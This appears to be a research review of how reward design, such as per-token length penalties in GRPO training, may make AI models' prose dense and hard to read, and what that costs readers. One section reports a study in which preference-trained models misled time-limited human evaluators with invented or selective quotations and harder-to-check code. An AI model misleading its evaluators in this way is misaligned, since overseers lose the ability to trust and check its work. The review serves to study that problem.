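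## Can rewarding correct answers and few words make prose dense?

In principle it can, and some simple arithmetic shows why. As an illustration, suppose a scoring rule adds 1 for each point an answer covers and subtracts a small amount, *L*, for each word. Suppose also that a point takes 20 words to state clearly, or 8 words in compressed form. Each version then earns

$$\text{clear} = 1 - 20L, \qquad \text{compressed} = 1 - 8L$$

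If the penalty per word is 0.03, the clear version scores 0.40 and the compressed version scores 0.76. For any penalty *L* per word, the gap is 12*L*, so the compressed version scores higher whenever *L* is above zero. A bonus for clarity reverses this only if it exceeds 12*L* per point.

| Cost per word (*L*) | Clear version earns | Compressed version earns | Clarity bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
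| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.125 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The highest-scoring answer drops no points until *L* exceeds 0.125, so a developer who measured only completeness would see no harm up to that value. The developer might even see an improvement at first, because the penalty that compresses explanations also removes padding, which adds words without adding to the score.

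The result can change if the grader sometimes misses a compressed point. If it does so with probability *q*, and never misses a clear point, the compressed version earns 1 − *q* − 8*L* on average, and the clear version wins only if *q* is greater than 12*L*. With a penalty of *L* = 0.03 per word, the grader would have to miss more than 36% of compressed points. A newcomer to the subject might well miss that many, but an AI judge that fills in gaps probably wouldn't.

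Unlike a penalty for each word, a fixed word limit rewards compression only when the clear version is too long. Within 200 words, a writer can fit 10 clear points or 25 compressed ones. If a complete answer needs only eight points, the clear version fits and compressing it doesn't increase the reward.

Points for correct answers work like the criteria in a rubric. When an automatic check rewards only the final result and there is a penalty for each word, an explanation can raise the model's total reward only if it helps the model get that result right.

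### A length penalty in a small model

Clark and colleagues propose that a pressure of this kind shaped how recent models write. Developers now reward models heavily for correct results in maths and code, and a model can handle only so much text at once, so saving space is useful. In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a small model with a penalty on length.

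The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each prompt described an event as a set of labelled parts, and the model had to turn it into one English sentence. One event had "he" as the agent, "mail" as the action, "a book" as the thing mailed and "the kids" as the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were both correct, but the second was one token longer.

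The reward for a sentence *y* was

$$R(y) = c(y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here *c* is 1 if every part of the event appears in its proper role and 0 if not, *f* is 1 if the model wrote a single well-formed sentence and 0 if not, |*y*| is the number of tokens, and *λ* is the penalty for each token. The sentence "The student knew that the answer was wrong." has nine tokens, counting the full stop. At *λ* = 0.03 its reward is 0.73, and leaving out "that" raises the reward to 0.76.

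Training covered three constructions that each have a shorter and a longer form: "the book (that) the professor wrote", "knew (that) the answer was wrong" and the two ways of mailing a book. For comparison, a fourth construction had two forms of equal length, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up". Clark and colleagues tried four values of *λ* (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), with and without a KL penalty. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 24 runs.

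### How the training algorithm works

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers often use for reasoning models. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This is called the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

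where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group and std is their standard deviation. Training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually needs a second model to estimate how well an answer should have scored. GRPO saves that expense by using the group average.

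Suppose a model gives eight answers to a prompt, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the seven wrong ones get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

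When every answer is correct, a length penalty makes their scores depend only on length. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the policy wrote 16 sentences for each prompt. If all 16 are correct, but eight include "that" and eight leave it out, then at *λ* = 0.01 the shorter sentences score 0.005 above the average and the longer ones 0.005 below it.

Standard GRPO would also divide those tiny differences by their standard deviation, 0.005, giving advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times larger would give the same advantages. Clark and colleagues left out this division so that the size of the penalty would matter. If a developer keeps it, even a very small length penalty may have a large effect on questions the model already answers correctly.

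### What the penalty did

Without the KL penalty, every run that penalized length ended with the model almost always using the shorter versions. For the two constructions with an optional "that", it used the shorter version more than 98% of the time, even when the length penalty was only 0.01 per token. It still did the task correctly.

In the control without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter version ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Correct sentences received the same reward in either version, so the model could drift towards one by chance. This indicates that an automatic correctness check alone didn't reliably produce terse sentences. It also means that a model's fixed habit of dropping "that" doesn't by itself prove there was a length penalty.

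With the KL penalty, the model moved towards the shorter versions more gradually as the charge rose. The formula for the best policy predicts a limited shift here. If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, the odds of the shorter one rise by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\lambda\,\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

Clark and colleagues set β to 0.04. If the starting model wrote the two versions equally often, saving one token would raise the shorter version's share to 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1.

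The KL penalty protects much less against compression when compressing saves more words. In the opening illustration, a compressed point is 12 words shorter. If each word is one token, a length penalty of 0.03 per token with the same β multiplies the odds of the compressed version by about 8,100. A model that initially compressed one point in a thousand would end up compressing 89% of them. Many developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, so the runs without it may better match how they train.

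Clark and colleagues also tested six constructions that training had not targeted.

| Shorter version | Longer version | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Shorter version became more likely |
| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | Shorter version became more likely |
| noticed the old house's roof | noticed the roof of the old house | Shorter version became more likely, but only without the KL penalty |
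| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No shift |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No shift |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | Little room for change, since the starting model already favoured the shorter version |

The habit of dropping "that" carried over to new sentence types, which suggests the model had learned more than a few fixed phrases. But it hadn't learned to save tokens wherever possible. The penalty had no effect on "in order to", which could easily have been shortened to "to", saving two tokens.

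A shorter version isn't always harder to read. "He mailed the kids a book" is as clear as "He mailed a book to the kids", and "to catch the train" is arguably better than "in order to catch the train". The harm probably comes from choosing the shorter version every time. People tend to keep an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so a model that always drops it removes the signal where readers most need it.

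The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can change grammar without any instruction to write densely. It is weaker evidence that such a penalty produces the other features of frontier models' writing, such as stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs, and objects given human feelings, like a worksheet that "hopes". Clark and colleagues suspect that these features save tokens too. For example, "this asymmetry bites" is shorter than "this asymmetry causes an issue". But they didn't train or test a model on any of these features.

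### Length in the training of reasoning models

Real reasoning training can affect length even when nobody intends it to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such effect to a division in GRPO. Leaving out the limit on the size of each step, the algorithm changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

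The inner sum runs over the tokens of answer *i*, and ∇ log π is the change that would make each token more likely. The problem is the division by |*y*<sub>i</sub>|, the length of the answer, which spreads the same advantage over however many tokens the answer contains.

Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so that each has an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Effect on each token |
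|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token than long ones. It also discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers first grew longer as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after progress had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Some of the growth in the length of reasoning models' working may therefore have been a side effect of the algorithm and not a sign of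 deeper reasoning. They also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although the published PPO formula doesn't contain it.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the same explanation and found that training on wrong answers contributed significantly to the extra length. *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports that, on school maths problems, 100 steps of GRPO increased the average length of wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's way of averaging. The algorithm didn't necessarily cause that gap. In the school maths test, wrong answers were already about 70 tokens longer before GRPO training, perhaps because harder problems take more working.

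The flaw seems to explain long, wandering answers better than dense ones. In theory it also favours short correct answers, but correct answers in the school maths test didn't get shorter. It can't explain Clark and colleagues' result, because they used the Dr. GRPO loss.

Other developers deliberately reward brevity. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. They had a model answer each problem in two popular datasets eight times. On more than half the problems, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

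For problems the model usually solved, they added a relative length reward. In effect, each correct answer also earned

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{average length of correct answers} - |y_i|}{k},\; -a,\; b\right)$$

where *k* sets the scale, and "clip" keeps the result between −*a* and *b*. An answer shorter than the average correct one gained a little, and a longer one lost a little. Wrong answers gained nothing from being short, so the model had no direct incentive to give up early.

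Mu and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model whose answers averaged 6,057 tokens. Training with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer cut the average by 6%. Adding the length reward increased the total cut to 26%, for an average of 4,492 tokens, with performance close to the original. With a tighter limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward cut the average by 20%, but accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%.

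Answers shrank by the largest percentage on easier problems. Under the tighter limit, they shrank by 40% on MATH-500 and by 11% on the much harder AIME 2024. The number of tokens saved per answer was similar, at about 1,200 and 1,100, because the MATH-500 answers were much shorter to begin with. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.6% on MATH-500 but barely changed on AIME.

A 40% reduction in length could help or hurt a reader, because the model may have stopped repeating unnecessary checks or may have written the same steps in fewer words. Mu and colleagues measured accuracy and length, which don't show which of these happened. Most of the tokens in such answers are working that the model writes before its conclusion, and many chatbots hide that working from the user. A length reward on reasoning would therefore make visible prose dense only if the model carried the habit of terse writing over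 from its working to the text users see.

### Does private reasoning leak into answers?

The AI researcher Peter Henderson has suggested that the style of a model's private reasoning leaks into the answers that users read. While reasoning, a model can refer to "the earlier case" or use a label it invented three paragraphs before, because the whole text is still available to it. A reader who sees only the answer doesn't have that context.

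A Claude user independently made a similar observation (slhck.info, 2026). The user reported that Claude, when asked to revise documents, refuted claims the documents had never explained, under labels such as "What holds up" and "What was wrong", and used phrases such as "the prior runs the other way". The user compared this to reasoning tokens spilling over and described the tone as that of an AI "proving its reasoning rather than informing a reader".

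Leakage would explain this complaint better than a simple per-word penalty. A label like "What was wrong" isn't especially short, but it makes sense only to someone who followed the working. One user's impression is weak evidence of a cause, though. A model might also write this way because it has just read the old draft and leaves out context that a reader who hasn't seen it would need.

Clark and colleagues' data are consistent with the idea but don't test it. Olmo Think is the only small open model that matches the frontier models' overuse of rare word pairs, and also the only one that writes out its reasoning before answering. But the training that taught it to reason may have changed its style in other ways too. The researchers also found reasoning text in three of Kimi K2.5's 70 essays and removed it, but the model's failure to keep its reasoning out of the reply is little evidence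 of whether that reasoning influenced the style of its answers. They didn't analyse the models' reasoning, so their results don't show whether the odd constructions are more common there than in the answers.

The small experiment on length penalties mildly supports the leakage theory, because a habit learned in some sentences spread to others. But it spread mainly to similar sentences, and a private proof differs much more from advice about a first dog than those sentences did from each other.

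### Writing for other models

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, blamed training for the decline in Claude's writing after Opus 4.6, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). He said Anthropic put more emphasis on maths and code in later models. It also trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models, which he considers the main reason for the style people call "Claudish".

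Kernion reasons that language models have far more working memory than people and pick up finer cues, so an explanation that suits another model can overload a person with information. He compares the process to people who talk mostly to one another and develop a way of speaking that outsiders find hard to follow.

If the reader in the opening illustration is a model, *q* is close to zero, because the model misses very few compressed points. This removes a reason to write clearly but doesn't by itself create a reason to compress, since a capable reader could understand the 20-word version just as well. Something else has to reward the shorter version, such as a penalty on tokens, a limit on space or a preference for more points. Kernion's account and Clark and colleagues' hypothesis therefore complement each other.

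Kernion attributes the problem to the balance between rewards for explanations that models understand and rewards for explanations that people understand. The more a developer trains on maths and code, he says, the more it has to reward simple explanations to compensate. He believes Anthropic found a better balance with Opus 5.5, though not necessarily a better one than Opus 4.6 had.

His account deserves weight because he works on the models. But the news report contains no measurements, and he was speaking the day after his company released Opus 5.5. Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 writes more plainly than Opus 5, which supports his claim of an improvement but doesn't show what caused it, since any successful effort to improve the writing would produce the same result. They also didn't measure Opus 4.6, so the claim that the decline began after that model remains untested.

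Kernion's explanation is about Claude, but the difficult features also appear in models from OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think. Either those developers trained their models in a similar way, or explanations written for other models are only part of the cause.

The two Opus models also provide a little evidence against a strict trade-off between saving tokens and writing plainly, because Opus 5.5 wrote more plainly than Opus 5 while using fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the newer model costs 40% less to run on typical work. In Clark and colleagues' study, 70 essays cost $3.04 from Opus 5 and $2.05 from Opus 5.5. The price per token was a fifth lower for Opus 5.5, so it used about 16% fewer tokens. The saving may have come from its hidden reasoning, so the essays themselves may not have been shorter.

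### Why nothing pushed back

In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert, who trains language models, argues that developers balance many goals, and that style gets less attention than goals with clear scores because it is hard to measure. He thinks no company is close to giving up performance in maths or coding for slightly better prose. He also expects that people will never read most of the text that AI agents produce.

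He complains that AI writing lacks a voice, which is a different fault from density, and he says more literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses. Still, his argument helps explain why a developer might tolerate dense writing. If another program reads most of a model's output, unclear sentences cause few visible failures, and the developer has little reason to add a clarity bonus.

However, neglect of style can't explain why prose became denser rather than wordier. A neglected style could drift towards padding as easily as towards compression, much as the small model drifted to either version of a sentence when length wasn't penalized. Human preference training has mostly rewarded longer answers, so Clark and colleagues think compression more likely comes from training with verifiable rewards. Rubrics could also cause it, because they can reward an extra point without rewarding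 its explanation.

### What a small experiment can't settle

Clark and colleagues showed that a length penalty is enough to make one small model drop optional words. To show that it made frontier models' prose dense, they would need to know which rewards those models received and what happened when a developer changed those rewards. They acknowledge that they would ideally establish the cause by studying frontier models during post-training, which they couldn't do at scale.

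Frontier training also differs from the experiment in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The small model was given every fact and wrote single sentences of at most 64 tokens, over 500 training steps. A frontier model writes long explanations and has to choose what to include. Its training may contain length penalties, but also examples and rewards that favour readable prose. A larger model that learns to compress its prose might do so in more kinds of writing. It might equally learn to be terse in code reports and plain in conversation, which would be harder for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

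A developer could tell these explanations apart by training copies of one reasoning model that differ in a single respect, then comparing their answers to ordinary questions. Because the explanations overlap, counting more odd constructions in finished models won't distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Change to one copy | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for length | Remove the charge and keep the same tasks | Plainer answers |
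| Explanations written for models | Have people judge the explanations instead | Plainer answers, even with the same charge for length |
| Leakage from reasoning | Charge for length only in the private reasoning | Denser answers than in a copy with no charge |
| Rewards for separate points | Replace the rubric total with one overall mark | Fewer compressed points at the same length |

Each copy would need to be trained with several random seeds, because identical rewards produced opposite habits in the small experiment. People would also need to read the output, since a model can drop every optional "that" and still be easy to follow.

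## What does hard-to-read writing cost the reader?

People, even experts, understand and remember less of a text when its sentences are hard to follow. Long explanations also make people more confident in an answer without helping them notice when it is wrong.

Most of the evidence on hard sentences comes from text that people wrote, such as contracts and medical articles. Clark and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether AI writing is harder to understand. There is also little direct evidence on density, because hardly anyone has tested readers on model answers that make the same points in more or fewer words.

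### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people online. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were hard, and the three models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations by combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty, in about nine words.

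People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still when the explanation was long. To find out whether that confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

*C*<sub>i</sub> is a person's confidence in right answer *i*, *C*<sub>j</sub> is their confidence in wrong answer *j*, and *I* is 1 if *C*<sub>i</sub> is higher than *C*<sub>j</sub> and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the person trusted the right answer more. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, so about 100 extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

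These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A specialist might have found errors in a long explanation that these readers couldn't. The researchers set no length limit for the long explanations, so these weren't necessarily padded. Stated certainty was more useful, because people judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right.

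Smaller studies have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Both studies compared an explanation with none, so they provide little evidence about how long an explanation should be.

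Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared answers of different lengths in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning problems. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven had a false conclusion planted after sound reasoning.

| Length of answer | Correctly judged when the answer was wrong | Correctly judged when the answer was right |
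|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 71% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

The medium answers look best, but each length had different questions, so the medium ones may have had easier problems. There were also only seven wrong answers, two or three per length, and the 95% confidence intervals for wrong answers overlap, at 13–42% for short, 36–71% for medium and 17–49% for long. If length did make the difference, perhaps the medium answers gave enough reasoning to expose the false conclusion without burying it.

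The amount of text can also change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued about UK policy with members of the public and shifted their views more than elite debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to about 51 words per reply, sent at the debaters' pace, its effect fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point agreement scale, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

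The limit changed speed and length together, so either could be responsible. Coaching also led the debaters to write 19% more words per message and make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, without a significant gain in persuasion. A change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, since the extra information may have been good. But that information gives readers more to check, and the amount may be growing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 factual claims per message, compared with 0.70 in a 2025 study that used the same persuasion prompt and older models.

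### Sentence structure and understanding

The clearest evidence that sentence structure affects understanding comes from contracts. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) tested lawyers' argument that contracts are hard to read because the law is full of specialised concepts. The study compared contract passages with plainer versions that had the same meaning. Across two experiments with 184 people, readers understood and remembered less of the originals.

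The most harmful feature was centre-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. MIT News' *Objection* reproduces a contract sentence in which a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from the verb. The plainer version finishes the sentence first and puts the definition after it. It has 51 words, four more than the original, so the improvement came from reordering, not cutting.

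Readers also did worse with rare words such as "lessor" and "lessee" than with common ones such as "landlord" and "tenant". The passive voice and unusual capital letters made no difference, although both are common in contracts.

Some of these findings should apply to AI writing. A long interruption between subject and verb strains memory no matter who wrote it, and Clark and colleagues found unusually long grammatical links in most frontier models' chat. The result for rare words is less relevant, because the models' rare word pairs, such as "reader-patience", can consist of familiar words. Martínez and colleagues didn't test stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs or a missing "that". Their result for the passive voice also shows that a feature can be common in difficult text without causing the difficulty.

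*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment covering more topics. The researchers had Google's Gemini rewrite 31 passages more simply while keeping the content, then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simpler versions or both. None of the readers reported a background in the topic they read about.

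Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simpler versions answered 48.2% correctly. With five options per question, random guessing would get about 20% right. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 to 5.5 points for law, finance and technology. The overall gain was about the same size when people had to answer without looking back at the text.

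The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, was about a lung disease. The original passage packed the facts into about 90 words, with phrases such as "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simpler version took about 115 words and explained that emphysema damages the air sacs. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to a comparison of dense and clear text. But the rewrite also used more familiar words, so not all of the gain came from spreading out the content.

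Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Guidroz and colleagues report that confidence rose significantly for literature and biology, with no clear gain in correct answers. A rater who says an answer was easy to follow may therefore have understood it less well than they think.

Even a large number of extra words can help the reader. In *Beyond Readability*, a study of medical documents, researchers made a doctor's visit notes more coherent, which lengthened them from 326 words to 1,219. Readers remembered more of the longer version. Revising a document about a clinical trial in the same way helped less. Readers recalled a median of 10.5 points instead of 9, but made as many errors as with the original.

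None of these experiments timed people reading a dense model answer. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) came close by comparing 496 articles with AI rewrites, but it used a program trained on eye-movement data to predict the reading times, so it doesn't show how long real readers would take.

### Checking answers against the clock

A reader who has to check an answer needs more than easy sentences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models on two tasks, before and after preference training, to see whether the training made errors harder to catch.

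In the first, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a story. They could consult the story, but reading all of its roughly 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers trained one version of the story model with a reward model for that task and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that people tended to write.

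| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved more of their wrong answers. People used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so less effort doesn't explain the increase.

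Training caused different problems on the two tasks. On the stories, it made the model's arguments easier to follow in one respect but harder to check. The original model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. The trained model argued consistently for one choice and supported its claims with invented or selective quotations.

The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the original model's. They had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, which let a reader check one step at a time. Evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy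 to find.

A 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. The reward models for the story task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model being trained was given only about the first tenth of a typical story, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86–88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had no way to learn the right answers and could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

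The critics repeated the story experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training hadn't improved it. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the original setup, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

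According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real evaluators often can't read everything either. That fairly describes many raters, but it is a weaker defence of training a model on questions it has no means of answering. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice.

The results from human readers still stand. People with limited time approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics didn't rerun that part of the study. But Wen and colleagues can no longer show that ordinary preference training would produce such answers. The result now applies to a narrower case, in which neither the model nor the reward model has enough information to get the answer right.

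It is less certain whether the programming result holds, because nobody has repeated the experiment with its problems fixed. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser code that was harder for people to check. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the experiment would be an example of pressure to keep output short making a model's work harder to check.

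Professional programmers also seem to check AI-written code more by running it than by reading it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91. Understanding the purpose of a change and writing feedback moved down from 4.12 to 5.04. The reviewers may find AI code harder to read or may just trust it less. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster when an AI agent's description of its changes was better organised, though those changes may also have been simpler.

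### When length or density might be worth it

Lawyers remembered more of contracts written in plain English, even though experts are the readers most likely to want dense text, since they don't need every step explained. In a follow-up study described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, more than 100 lawyers recalled about 45% of the original contracts and more than 50% of the plainer versions. Non-lawyers recalled about 38% of the originals and 45–50% of the plainer versions. A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written and equally enforceable.

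But contracts are hard to read mainly because of interrupted sentences and rare words, and a short note full of familiar abbreviations is a different kind of text. An engineer who reads twenty bug reports a day may well prefer such a note. Guidroz and colleagues excluded readers with a background in the subject, so we can't tell from their results either what experienced readers prefer.

A fuller answer can also save the reader from asking another question. Suppose 100 extra words take 25 seconds to read, and a follow-up question takes a minute to write and have answered. The extra words save time on average if they prevent the follow-up more than 42% of the time. In the leftover rice example, the sentence about reheating probably saves time because the user asked about it, but a paragraph on the history of food safety wouldn't. This calculation applies only if readers know what is missing.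 The best argument for completeness is that they may not, since someone who has never heard that reheating leaves the poison intact won't think to ask about it.

Unlike people reading a contract, chatbot users can ask for a simpler version. This makes a dense answer less of a problem if they notice that they haven't understood it. But readers' confidence that they have understood a text is only weakly related to how well they understood it, which suggests that they often won't notice.

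Readers may get used to the style, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out. The lawyers had years of practice with legalese and still remembered more of the plain versions, so practice doesn't seem to remove all of the difficulty.

People may also adapt by reading less. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention check inside its explanations, and some participants missed it. The researchers think people skip the details when a task is easy and the AI agrees with their first impression. Skipping saves time when the answer is right, but readers who skip won't notice a mistake they share with the model.

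## Can the preference for length be taken out of the reward?

Researchers have several ways to largely stop a reward model from favouring long answers. Language models trained on the corrected scores write much shorter answers, usually with no loss of quality according to AI judges. But nobody has shown that the shorter answers are easier to read. The experiments mostly measured length, accuracy and overall preference, which can't show whether an answer lost padding or explanations.

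### A charge for each token

The simplest method is a length penalty, with a charge of α per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Choosing α is harder than it looks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that the right charge depends on the covariance between reward and length, which can keep changing as the policy learns to write differently. To leave no correlation between the new reward and length, α has to satisfy

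$$\mathrm{Cov}(r-\alpha\,\mathrm{len},\ \mathrm{len}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\mathrm{len})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{\mathrm{len}}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the correlation is 0.45. The right charge is then 0.0045 per token. If the correlation later falls to 0.10, the right charge falls to 0.0010. A developer who keeps the old charge now has a reward that correlates with length at about −0.33, so it favours short answers.

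Chen and colleagues tested the length penalty alongside several other adjustments. They ran each method with many settings and compared the best GPT-4 score each reached at a given average answer length. The length penalty beat the uncorrected reward. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short, but GPT-4 rated them lower. Capping the reward an answer could receive helped at some limits but stopped the policy from learning at others.

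As the earlier arithmetic showed, a per-token charge also favours compressed prose.

### Two scores instead of one

ODIN, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of internal numbers, *h*, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the score. ODIN has two such layers, or heads. One gives a quality score, *r*<sub>Q</sub> = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*h*, and the other gives a length score, *r*<sub>L</sub> = *W*<sub>L</sub>*h*. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

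$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q,\mathrm{len})| - \rho(r_L,\mathrm{len}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores. The second reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with it at all. The third pushes the two heads to use different parts of the internal representation. Together they let the length head account for the part of the raters' choices that length can explain. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on *r*<sub>Q</sub> alone.

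Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
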